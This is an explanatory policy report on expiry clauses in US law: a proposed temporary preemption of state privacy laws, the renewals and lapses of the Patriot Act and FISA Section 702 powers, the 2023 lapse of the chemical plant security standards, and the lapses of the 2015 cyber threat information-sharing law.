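Kerry and his Brookings colleagues proposed a compromise on preemption in 2020. A federal act would override "inconsistent" state laws on the collection, processing, sharing and security of data, even those with stronger protections. Certain other state laws, including those on breach notification, would survive. Starting eight years after enactment, states could pass new laws that explicitly supplemented the federal act and were more protective.

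Kerry and colleagues took the idea, wording and length of this "partial" sunset from the 1996 credit reporting amendments. It has the same drawback that older state laws would not revive, so California would have to pass the stricter parts of its privacy act again.

The FTC would also keep the power to preempt a later state law that directly conflicted with the federal act. It could do the same when two states' laws conflicted with each other in a way that burdened interstate commerce. An FTC that disliked state regulation could use those powers to undo much of what the states gained from the expiry date.

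The proposal's eight years would begin at enactment, but people would get rights to see, correct and delete their data only after two years, and enforcement would begin six months after that. Congress would therefore have about five and a half years of evidence on how the enforced rights worked before the states could act, and less in practice, since a renewal bill takes time to pass.

Kerry and colleagues expected companies to lobby to remove the expiry date, as lenders had in 2003, and advocates to try to keep it and improve the federal law. They thought the debate itself would be valuable and that, if Congress did nothing, states could respond to whatever problems had emerged. Given what happened in 2003, though, a state legislator should probably treat the clause as something to bargain with in the seventh or eighth year rather than as a guarantee that state power will return.

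Businesses have reason to object to preemption that expires after eight years. Brookings' *Preemption* (2020), a shorter version of the report, describes preemption as "the paramount goal for corporations" in the conversations behind the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, asks for "one single national framework" that would end the patchwork of state laws. A company that rebuilt its data systems for a national standard would not want to rebuild them for several states eight years later, and it could not know in advance what those states would require.

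The objection is weaker for privacy than for factories or vehicles, because companies usually replace much of their software within eight years. The federal duties would not expire, so money spent on meeting them would not be wasted, and nothing would change until a state passed a new law. Uncertainty would still burden companies, especially small ones without lawyers to follow fifty legislatures, but the partial sunset would limit that burden far better than a full one.

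Eight years is a long time for the states. If Congress had imposed an eight-year override of state law in 2018, when California passed its privacy act, it would have lasted until 2026. In that period, more than twenty other states passed comprehensive privacy laws, and California created its privacy agency and its deletion website. Some of those ideas might have appeared in federal law instead, but Congress's record gives little reason to expect it. A three- or four-year term would address more of the states' objection, but it would give companies much less certainty in return for accepting federal duties.

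Neither the 2022 bill nor the 2024 bill put an expiry date on preemption. Adding one might not have been enough to pass them, because members of Congress also disagreed about private lawsuits and, in 2024, about civil rights. An expiry date can make preemption more acceptable to its opponents, but it doesn't settle what the federal law should require or who may enforce it.

### Useful variety or a costly patchwork

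The state laws have become more alike without federal help. The comprehensive privacy laws other than California's use the structure and many of the definitions of a bill that failed in Washington State. Virginia passed the first of them in 2021, and Kerry counts nineteen. FPF reports that state laws now protect a majority of US residents and that the SECURE Data Act closely resembles the narrower state laws, such as Kentucky's and Tennessee's.

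This similarity weakens the argument that companies face fifty incompatible systems. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency* supports one federal ceiling but says the bill "largely tracks the familiar state privacy architecture" that businesses have been building toward. If so, a federal law would save businesses less than they might have hoped in 2018. At the June hearing, the head of Kentucky's chamber of commerce said small businesses were struggling with the differences between states (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026). But many state laws apply only to companies that handle data on at least 100,000 of the state's residents, which spares most small firms.

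State privacy laws are more alike in form than in how much they protect people. Most of these laws let a company set its own limits by disclosing its purposes in a privacy policy that few customers read. Maryland and Connecticut have adopted stricter limits, closer to those in the 2022 federal bill. More than half the states still have no comprehensive privacy law. Kerry and colleagues pointed out that even breach notification, a much simpler idea, took more than fifteen years to reach every state.

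It is harder to judge whether state laws reduced the pressure for a national one. Technology companies have asked for a national privacy law as state laws have multiplied, much as carmakers did over emissions. But each new state law gives more officials and legislators something to defend. Kerry and his colleagues warned in 2020 that having many state laws might make a federal one harder to pass. The shift from the 53 to 2 vote in 2022 to the party-line split in 2026 fits that warning, though the later bill also offered Democrats much less in return for preemption.

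Alvarez blames the companies for the patchwork of state laws, because they opposed federal bills that would have preempted those laws. She is at least partly right. Even companies that supported privacy law strongly opposed private lawsuits. By holding out for a federal law that preempted state laws without allowing such lawsuits, they ended up with more state laws to follow.

The state laws did more good than critics of the patchwork suggest, though they protected people unevenly. Residents of states that acted had protection while Congress was deadlocked, and the 2022 bill would probably have been better for everyone else. Suspending state breach and privacy laws in 2005 until Congress could agree on national rules would have been worse than either the state laws or the bill, because Americans would have gone more than twenty years without most of the protections they now have.

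## Surveillance law: what expiry dates did to the Patriot Act and Section 702

Every few years, Congress has faced a deadline on the government's power to collect private records and messages, though it has never faced one on consumer privacy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it put expiry dates on several new surveillance powers, and it later did the same for a large programme aimed at foreigners abroad. None of these laws overrides state law, but they provide more examples of how Congress handles expiry dates. It has dealt with surveillance deadlines more than a dozen times, while the credit reporting override came up for renewal only once. Congress often changed only the date, sometimes rewrote the law, and occasionally let a power end.

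### Business records and foreigners' messages

Both main temporary powers are part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which created a secret court to rule on government requests to spy inside the United States. To wiretap someone under the original act, officials must show this court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group.

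Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 expanded the FBI's power to demand business records. Liu (2021), in *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, explains that before then the FBI could use FISA to demand records from only four kinds of business, including storage facilities and car rental firms, and needed specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign agent. Section 215 let it demand "any tangible things" from anyone, and at first it only had to state that it wanted them for a national security investigation. From 2006 the government used this section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included phone numbers and the dates and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

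Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, covers the content of messages. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets and store and search what they collect. If the surveillance court approves it, the agencies may collect for up to a year and order American phone, email and internet companies to help. The court does not rule on individual targets, who must be foreigners the agencies reasonably believe are abroad. There were 349,823 targets in 2025.

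When a target writes to someone in the United States, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI can then search without a warrant for an American's name or email address in the stored messages. Most of the argument over Section 702 is about these searches.

### From sixteen temporary powers to three

Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. The table shows what happened to them. Its dates come from Liu, a Congressional Research Service comparison of the 2006 bills, and Lynch's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* (2017). Lynch was a senior lawyer for the House subcommittee that handled several of the renewals.

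| Date the powers were due to end | What Congress did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2005 | Passed two stopgaps, then made fourteen provisions permanent in March 2006 | 31 December 2009 for the rest |
| 31 December 2009 | Added a two-month extension to a defence spending law | 28 February 2010 |
| 28 February 2010 | Extended them for a year | 28 February 2011 |
| 28 February 2011 | Extended them for three months | 27 May 2011 |
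| 27 May 2011 | Extended them for four years, hours before the deadline | 1 June 2015 |
| 1 June 2015 | Let them lapse, then passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day | 15 December 2019 |
| 15 December 2019 | Added a three-month extension to a stopgap spending law | 15 March 2020 |
| 15 March 2020 | Let them lapse | None |

The first deadline led to a serious review. One member of Congress complained in 2005 that the Justice Department had spent years ignoring or rebuffing questions about how it used the act. The department supplied figures and examples only that April, when it realised that Congress would not renew the act without them. Librarians had campaigned against Section 215, and a court case was under way over orders that barred companies from revealing FBI demands for records. The 2006 law required the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an investigation.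 It also let recipients challenge orders before the surveillance court and allowed only three senior FBI officials to approve requests for library, medical and certain other records.

Section 215 and two other powers remained temporary after that. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target who keeps changing phones. The other, the "lone wolf" provision, let the government use FISA against a foreigner engaged in international terrorism without linking that person to any group.

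The four extensions between 2009 and 2011 changed only the expiry date, even though Congress had reason to reconsider at least one of the powers. In September 2009 the Justice Department told the Senate that it had never used the lone wolf provision in an investigation. Congress renewed the provision six more times. In 2011 the House voted at least seven times on the extensions. The last of the four extensions passed so late that President Obama, who was abroad, had a machine sign it.

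Some critics also thought the expiry dates covered the wrong powers. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Congress more urgently needed to change the law on national security letters, which the FBI uses to demand records without going to a court. Government audits had found widespread misuse of the letters, but the law behind them had no expiry date. Members of Congress proposed changes during the 2009 debate anyway, without success. A deadline on one power can give Congress an occasion to amend another, as the 2006 renewal did with the letters, but the pressure to act is weaker.

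### The leak, the court ruling and the lapse of 2015

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed the agency's bulk collection of phone records. In May 2014 the House voted 303 to 121 for a bill to end it. In November a similar bill won 58 votes in the Senate, two short of the 60 it needed to advance. Section 215 was not due to expire for another six months, so senators who opposed the bill could keep the programme by voting no.

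On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, because the phone records of nearly everyone could not all be "relevant" to an investigation. The judges did not order the programme to stop, since Congress was about to debate it. Six days later the House passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 338 votes to 88. Senate leaders wanted to extend the old law unchanged but could not get the votes, so Section 215 and two other surveillance powers expired on 1 June. The Senate passed the House bill the next day, 67 to 32.

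The act required each demand for records to name a "specific selection term", such as a person, an account or a device. A whole postcode area or phone company no longer qualified. The government could still follow connections between callers in terrorism investigations. If Alice called Bob and Bob called Charles, the government could get the records of both calls with one order based on Alice's number. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA had to ask for them.

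Lynch disliked expiry dates but concluded that without this one the phone records programme might have survived. The November 2014 vote supports her conclusion, since a majority of senators backed reform then but could not pass it. But the court ruling, as well as the deadline, came between the two votes, and it had made the old law an unreliable basis for bulk collection even if Congress extended it. Both the ruling and the deadline followed two years of public argument that began with a leak.

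### The powers that Congress never restored

The new phone records programme worked badly. Liu reports that in 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records after finding that companies had sent it data it had no right to receive. The NSA had stopped using the programme by February 2020, when a federal privacy board reported that it had cost about $100 million since 2015 and led to one significant investigation.

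The House voted on 11 March 2020 to end the phone records programme and renew the three temporary powers with further limits. The powers expired on 15 March. The Senate passed a 77-day extension on 16 March, according to FPRI's *The FBI's FISA Process Is Broken* (2020), but the House left Washington without voting on it. In May the Senate passed its own version of the full bill, 80 to 16. The Justice Department objected to the added privacy rules, President Trump threatened a veto, and House leaders gave up on a vote. On 1 June they asked for negotiations with the Senate, but no agreement followed.

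On expiry, the law reverted to the text of FISA as it stood on 25 October 2001, the day before the Patriot Act became law. The FBI could again demand records from only the four original kinds of business, and only with specific facts about a foreign agent. The FBI kept the wider powers for investigations that had begun, or possible offences that had taken place, before the expiry date. An investigation of a foreign spy service can stay open for many years, so this exemption may have preserved much of the FBI's wider power.

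The law that lapsed in 2020 had lost much of its value before Congress abandoned it, so the lapse does not prove that an expiry date can remove a bad law. The FBI could still use ordinary warrants and grand jury subpoenas in criminal cases, and national security letters for some phone and bank records. Few officials were willing to accept new limits to get the old powers back.

### Section 702 up to the tied vote of 2024

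Section 702 replaced the Protect America Act, a 180-day law passed in August 2007 that let the government collect foreigners' messages through American companies with little court review. Congress extended the law by fifteen days, let it expire in February 2008, and passed Section 702 five months later, giving the surveillance court more to review. The companion Section 704 required the government to get a court order before spying on an American abroad.

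| Date Section 702 was due to end | What Congress did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2012 | Renewed it unchanged: 301–118 in the House, 73–23 in the Senate | 31 December 2017 |
| 31 December 2017 | Passed a short extension, then renewed it with some limits in January 2018: 256–164 and 65–34 | 31 December 2023 |
| 31 December 2023 | Extended it to April 2024 in the annual defence law, then renewed it with many changes: 273–147 and 60–34 | 20 April 2026 |

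The 2012 renewal passed the Senate three days before the deadline. Snowden's documents, which described the programme in detail, came out less than six months later. By the next deadline, in 2017, Congress had a long public report on Section 702 from the federal privacy board. The 2018 law required rules for searching the data and made the FBI get a court order before reading the results of some searches in ordinary criminal cases. It also restricted "abouts" collection, in which the NSA had gathered messages that mentioned a target but were neither to nor from one. The NSA had already stopped this collection in 2017, after admitting that it had broken the court's rules.

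Evidence of misuse mattered more in the next round. In May 2023 the government released a surveillance court opinion describing "persistent and widespread" violations by the FBI. *FBI Section 702 query violations* counts more than 278,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2022. The subjects included racial justice protesters, suspects in the Capitol attack, and donors to a congressional campaign.

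On 12 April 2024 the House voted 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant for most searches for Americans' messages. Both parties split, and the amendment failed because a tie defeats an amendment under House rules. To win over reluctant Republicans, House leaders had also cut the length of the renewal from five years to two. The shorter renewal gave opponents of warrantless searches another chance within two years, which they would not have had under a permanent law.

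The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act left out the warrant rule but made more than fifty other reforms, according to a fact sheet by Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee. FBI staff need approval from a supervisor or lawyer before most searches for Americans, and from the deputy director before searching for politicians or journalists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The act also banned abouts collection outright. But it widened the programme by letting agencies collect information on the foreign drug trade and enlist almost any business with access to equipment that carries or stores messages, apart from places such as hotels and restaurants. Because a deadline obliges Congress to pass something, supporters of a surveillance power can use the bill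 to expand that power.

### Fewer searches, and the reasons for the fall

The FBI ran nearly three million searches for Americans' information in 2021, more than half of them checks on possible victims of foreign hacking. The number fell to 119,383 in 2022 and 57,094 in 2023. It fell again after the 2024 law, to 5,518 that year, then rose by about a third to 7,413 in 2025. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) notes that the intelligence director's office described this rise as a slight increase.

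Most of the drop came before Congress acted. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI changed its computer systems so that staff no longer searched Section 702 data by default, and it began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The 2024 act wrote similar approval rules into law, which makes them harder to abandon. The FBI was responding to criticism from the surveillance court, but it also knew that Section 702 would expire at the end of 2023 and that it would have to defend its record. Nobody can say how much each of these influenced the changes.

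The recent figures may also be too low. Goitein (2026) said in testimony published by the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, that the FBI had failed to track all its searches. The argument over warrants is about who should approve a search, so even a real fall in the count does not settle it.

Courts disagree on whether the FBI needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. In a decision made public in early 2025, a federal district judge in New York held that it generally does. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes this as the first such ruling, and the case is on appeal. Defenders of the searches reply that the government may read what it has already collected lawfully, just as the FBI needs no warrant for tax returns the government already holds. CSIS's *Section 702* notes that the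 surveillance court has accepted this reasoning four times. The tax comparison seems weak, because people know they are sending their returns to the government.

### The expiry of 2026

In April 2026, Republican leaders tried to extend Section 702 for five years, then for eighteen months, but lost both votes when members of their own party defected. Three days before it was due to expire, Congress extended it by ten days. Senator Ron Wyden, a long-standing critic of the programme, could have blocked the extension but allowed it to pass. He argued that a stopgap "makes reform more likely and expiration makes reform less likely", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension* (2026).

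On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, with 42 Democrats voting for it and 22 Republicans against, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Backs Controversial Spy Powers Law After Several Tries* (2026). The bill included tougher penalties for misuse and required the FBI to provide written statements for searches involving Americans, but the Senate did not pass it. The next day Congress agreed to a second short extension, to 12 June, which the House approved 261 to 111. In return, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee promised Wyden that the government would release a secret surveillance court opinion within fifteen days, according to Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The committee's leaders wrote to ask for the court's March order, but the government had not published it by early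 December.

By June the dispute also involved matters unrelated to surveillance. Many members objected to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence. Trump had also tried to tie the renewal to a voting bill that could not pass, according to Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026). On 5 June seven Republican senators joined Democrats to block a vote on renewal. On 11 June the House failed to pass another short extension and left for recess. Section 702 expired the next day, for the first time since its enactment in 2008.

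### Why collection continued

The agencies did not have to stop collecting, because the 2008 law contains a savings clause. This kind of clause, unlike the savings clauses in preemption law, keeps official decisions in force after the statute that authorised them ends. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that any order, authorisation or directive issued under Section 702 continues until its own expiry date.

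The surveillance court approved a new certification in March 2026, about a month before the first deadline. Certifications last up to a year, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to the Brennan Center. Companies must still obey directives they have already received, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. They also keep their protection from lawsuits.

Officials had some grounds for concern, because a company might go to court and stop supplying messages while it waited for a ruling. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, found that people on all sides expected such a challenge to fail. There was also a precedent. When a company refused to comply with a directive under the Protect America Act, the surveillance court held in 2008 that it could still enforce the directive after the act had expired. Lynch writes that the 2008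 lapse left a five-month intelligence gap. That may overstate its effect, since the act allowed authorisations of up to a year, and any full-year authorisation would have lasted until Congress passed Section 702 in July.

The fallback from March 2027 is much harsher than the one in 2020. To collect through American companies, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. It could not realistically prepare some 350,000 applications, and many targets would not meet the test. Agencies could still collect abroad by other means. According to McDaniel, the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702.

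Expiry also removed a protection for Americans. The end date applied to the whole 2008 title, so it repealed Section 704, which required a court order to spy on Americans overseas. The statute's supporters in Congress were already considering an alternative with less oversight. On 6 June two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. President George W. Bush had run a similar programme outside FISA until the press exposed it in 2005. That history lends some support to Wyden's remark in April, because an administration that has lost a statutory power may decide to act without one, leaving Congress with less control than before.

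A savings clause reduces the damage from a missed deadline, but also the pressure to meet it. Congress let Section 702 lapse, which would have little practical effect for nine months. Legislators could also put a savings clause in a temporary override of state law. If the clause kept federal approvals valid after the override expired, companies holding them might remain exempt from state rules until the approvals ran out. An agency could then prolong the override's effect by issuing long-lasting approvals shortly before the end date.

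In November three senior officials, including the Attorney General and the head of the CIA, asked Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would put lives at risk. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to add the renewal to the annual defence bill before a new Democratic majority, more likely to demand changes, took office in January. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named Himes and Senator Mark Warner among the Democrats who supported acting early. More than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defence bill because members would have no separate debate or vote on warrants. By early December Congress had not restored the power.

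### Whether expiry dates restrain surveillance

Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that expiry dates do more harm than good to civil liberties. Berman says that supporters, who expect a legislature to think more calmly once a crisis has passed, misjudge how conditions will change by the expiry date and underestimate the president's influence over counterterrorism policy. The promise of a later review also makes a harsh law easier to pass, because doubtful legislators can tell themselves that it is temporary. If the review then changes little, the expiry date has helped to entrench the mistake it was meant to correct.

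*Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), by the political scientist John Finn, also questions whether expiry dates improve deliberation on antiterrorism laws. This is a different test from whether a renewal changed the text, because legislators could study a power thoroughly and keep it as it is, or amend it heavily in a rushed bargain that few of them understood.

The renewals of 2009 to 2012 fit Berman's and Finn's accounts well, but both wrote before Snowden's disclosures, and the later record supports them less. Congress ended bulk collection in 2015, tightened the rules on searches in 2018 and 2024, and let three powers lapse in 2020. Berman's claim that expiry dates help harsh laws to pass is harder to test. The Patriot Act passed the Senate 98 to 1 and the House 357 to 66 in 2001, so it would probably have passed without expiry dates, though some of its powers might have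 been narrower. The same worry applies to temporary overrides of state law, such as the internet tax ban.

Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, defends expiry dates on the ground that they return some power from the president to Congress. Lauenroth contrasts the Section 702 renewals with the 2001 and 2002 authorisations for military force, which had no end date, and argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have led to a narrower 2001 authorisation. That is too confident, given how often Congress extended the lone wolf power without asking whether anyone needed it. But expiry dates do strengthen Congress's position. Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to limit a permanent power over a president's veto, whereas a president who wants to keep an expiring power needs Congress to pass a bill.

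Congress changed these powers most at renewals when members already had evidence of a problem that the executive branch could not easily dismiss: a leak in 2013, a court ruling in 2015, and the surveillance court's findings about the FBI before 2024. In 2012 the same programme was running under the same law, but the public knew little about it and Congress changed nothing. Deadlines sometimes helped bring out evidence, as in 2005, when the Justice Department finally answered questions. More often, the evidence came from people outside the renewal process.

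Renewing a surveillance power can do harm when legislators don't know how it is being used. In *ACLU v. Clapper*, the government argued that Congress had approved the bulk collection of phone records by renewing Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The surveillance court had accepted a version of this argument in 2013, but the appeals court rejected it because many members of Congress had not known that the programme existed.

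## Chemical plants and cyber threats: security programmes that lapsed

When Section 702 expired in June 2026, a savings clause allowed the surveillance to continue. Two other federal security programmes had less protection against a missed deadline. One required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists until Congress let it lapse in July 2023. The other, a law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share warnings about hackers, lapsed twice between September 2025 and February 2026. Both had bipartisan support, and large majorities in each party backed the chemical programme.

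### What chemical plants had to do

Congress created the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2006, in one section of a homeland security spending law. The section directed the Department of Homeland Security to write security rules for high-risk plants and set that authority to expire after three years, because Congress expected to pass a fuller law by then. The department started the programme in 2007, and Congress kept extending it. The last extension, in July 2020, ran until 27 July 2023, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire* (2023).

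The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, later took over the programme. *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how it worked. Plants had to report their stocks of any of more than 300 listed chemicals if they held more than a set amount. CISA then decided which plants were high-risk, based mainly on the quantity and concentration of these chemicals they held. About 3,200 plants qualified in 2023, or 7 per cent of the roughly 45,000 that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals.

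Each high-risk plant had to write a security plan that met eighteen standards, on subjects such as access, cybersecurity and staff training. Plants could choose how to meet each standard, but their plans needed CISA's approval. The agency's inspectors were supposed to visit every two years, and it could order a plant to correct any failings.

Plants also had to check whether staff and unescorted visitors with access to sensitive areas had terrorist ties. Companies cannot search the government's terrorist watchlist themselves, so from 2015 CISA offered to do it for them. It started with the plants at greatest risk and extended the checks to all high-risk plants in 2019. By July 2023 it was continuously checking about 500,000 people.

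The federal standards were a minimum, and the statute let a state impose stricter security rules on its chemical plants unless they actually conflicted with federal law. The statute's expiry therefore did not return any power to the states, and it ended the federal duties without replacing them.

### One objection, two days before the lapse

On 25 July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two years. The next day Senator Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, asked for unanimous consent to pass the House bill. This procedure allows a bill to pass without debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects, but Senator Rand Paul objected.

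The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023) contains the exchange. Paul said he would let the extension through if the Senate attached his Duplication Scoring Act, which would require a check on whether each new bill repeated an existing programme. Peters's committee had approved that act earlier in the year, but he said other committees had concerns about it, and he refused to accept an unrelated measure as a condition of renewal.

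After Paul objected, Senate leaders could still pass the bill, but they would have to schedule a debate and, if he kept resisting, find sixty votes to end it, which can take most of a week. The Senate was busy with the annual defence bill and about to leave for its recess. The programme expired at the end of the following day.

Senators accept unanimous consent because they could pass very little without it. Later in the same session Senator Brian Schatz, complaining about a colleague who was holding up more than 250 military promotions, said that "every Senator has enormous power" and that he could probably block the defence bill himself. Unanimous consent works for routine business as long as senators use their power to object sparingly. An expiry date makes that power more valuable, because an objector can end the law by delaying the renewal bill for just a few days.

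The objection explains why the programme lapsed in July 2023, but not why it remained lapsed more than three years later. Senate leaders had plenty of time after the recess to hold a full debate. But once the deadline had passed, supporters could no longer use it to press for a vote, and a bill to revive the programme had to compete with Congress's other business.

### What stopped, and what replaced it

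CISA suspended enforcement immediately. According to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, plants no longer had to report their chemicals or follow their approved plans, though the agency encouraged them to keep their security measures. In a notice added that autumn and quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023), CISA said the lapse was preventing an average of 160 inspections and 9,000 watchlist checks a month. At that rate, CISA would have missed more than 6,000 inspections by December 2026.

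The replacement, ChemLock, was voluntary. CISA had started it as a pilot in 2021 and, after the lapse, expanded its free assessments, exercises and training. Then the government cut the agency's staff. GAO reports that CISA had 214 people working on chemical security in September 2024 and 52 a year later. The agency has since stopped most of ChemLock's on-site assessments. Companies told GAO that they had lost contacts who knew their plants well, and some no longer knew whom to call.

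There is little sign that states filled the gap, and GAO describes plant owners as now deciding for themselves what security they need. States were already free to regulate plant security, so the lapse gave them no new power. A state could have ordered its own inspections, but it would have had more trouble replacing the staff checks because the federal government controls the watchlist.

Everyone GAO interviewed in the industry named the loss of those checks as the biggest problem since the lapse, and CISA officials agreed. The interviews covered only an industry council, three trade associations and six companies, all with experience of the programme. GAO recommended that CISA find a way for plants to have people checked voluntarily, perhaps through vetting schemes the department already runs for transport workers. The department refused in August 2026. It cited privacy, legal and resource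 problems and said its existing help was enough, but GAO did not accept that answer.

Some other federal rules still apply to chemical plants. In 2021 GAO compared the standards with eight other federal programmes and found that six had overlapping requirements for some plants. But the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) warned that voluntary measures could weaken. A plant may keep its fences and cameras, for example, but stop paying people to monitor them. Peters had pointed out that new plants would never have to install such measures, so the effect of the lapse should grow over time.

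### The case against renewal

Paul argued that owners already have good reasons to protect expensive plants, and that insurers made them put up fences long before 2001. He thought the rules were costly, and that big companies liked them because they kept smaller competitors out. He also complained that, since the programme's last renewal, the Senate committee had held no hearings on whether it worked.

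The complaint about hearings was strong, because an expiry date is supposed to prompt that kind of review. The programme's benefits were also uncertain. GAO had earlier told the department to measure how far the programme reduced plants' vulnerability, according to HSToday's *GAO: DHS Should Take Actions to Measure Reduction in Chemical Facility Vulnerability*. The staff checks found 13 people on the watchlist among about 500,000, or roughly one in 38,000. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on the checks, or around $300,000 per match over eight years, not counting what companies spent. That seems cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but being on the watchlist does not prove that anyone was.

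The argument from insurance is weaker. Owners insure their own property and may carry some liability cover, but a disaster at a plant could cost its neighbours far more than the company could pay. The department estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a site using high-risk chemicals. An owner who considers only the company's losses will spend too little on preventing such a disaster.

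Paul also overstated how much of the programme was redundant. He told the Senate that GAO had found "much of this program" duplicated other agencies' work, but the agency's 2021 report found overlaps affecting certain plants. It also found possible gaps, because Congress had exempted some kinds of site from the standards.

The American Chemistry Council, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and several large manufacturers all wanted a five-year renewal. Their support fits his theory about large companies, but it has other explanations. Companies that had already paid for security would not want to compete with new plants that could skip it, and they could not get watchlist checks any other way.

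Nobody collected data on how plants behaved after the rules lapsed. CISA had not assessed the effects by June 2026, and it no longer has the authority to make plants report what they hold. When GAO tried to examine the old inspection records, it found that CISA had not kept them in a reliable form. A few years without an attack would not show whether the programme was useful either, because such attacks are so rare that a useful programme and a useless one could have the same record for decades.

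### The law on sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to tell each other and the government about signs of an attack, such as malicious code or a suspicious internet address, by removing legal risks. It imposes no duties on them. Companies that share such information under the act's terms are protected from lawsuits, including antitrust suits that might otherwise treat cooperation between competitors as collusion. Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026* adds that the information stays exempt from public records requests and that sharing it does not waive legal privilege. The act also limits regulators' use of what companies share and lets companies monitor their own networks for threats.

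Unlike the chemical standards, the act overrides state law. It displaces state restrictions on the activities it authorises and exempts shared threat information from state public records laws. Congress gave these provisions a ten-year term, ending on 30 September 2025. Information companies shared before that date would stay protected, but information they shared afterwards would not, and state restrictions would apply to it again.

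Lawyers and officials often call the act "CISA 2015", which can be confused with the agency CISA. Congress established the agency later, in 2018, and it runs the government's system for receiving threat information.

### Two lapses and three short extensions

Paul had become chairman of the homeland security committee by the time the act came up for renewal. Engadget's *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week* reports that he planned to revise it but cancelled those plans after a backlash from colleagues, and the committee approved nothing before the deadline. House Republicans put a short extension in the government funding bill, but Democrats would not support the bill unless it also extended tax credits for health insurance. With that dispute unresolved, the government shut down and the cyber act expired.

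The dates in the table come from Inside Privacy's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, Bergeson's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026), and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

| Date the act was due to end | What Congress did | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let it lapse for six weeks, then renewed it on 12 November in the law that reopened the government | 30 January 2026 |
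| 30 January 2026 | Let it lapse for a few days, then renewed it on 3 February in a spending law, retroactively to 30 September 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it on 2 September in a stopgap spending law | 11 December 2026 |

Each of these extensions was a line in a spending law, not a separate decision about cyber security, so the act survived when Congress funded the government and lapsed when it didn't. The chemical standards had the opposite problem in 2023. Their July expiry date did not coincide with a funding deadline, so they avoided any shutdown, but Congress had no must-pass bill to attach an extension to. One senator could stop the chemical extension by objecting, whereas stopping a line in a spending law would mean holding up the whole law.

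### Whether companies stopped sharing

Before the first lapse, an industry coalition warned of "a more complex and dangerous" security landscape. The limited evidence since then suggests a smaller effect. Michael Daniel runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies exchange threat information. A year after the original expiry, he said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

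Daniel mostly sees companies that already cooperate, and his remark covered the whole year, when the act was in force most of the time. It is therefore weak evidence of what happened during the six weeks without the act. He noticed fewer alerts from the agency CISA, but he blamed cuts in staff and money rather than the lapses.

A small effect would make sense, because companies share threat information to get information from others in return, and their staff, contracts and computer links were still in place after 30 September. Many probably also expected Congress to revive the act and cover the gap, as it did in February. The chemical lapse was more serious in this respect, because it ended duties that cost companies money and a check they could not perform themselves.

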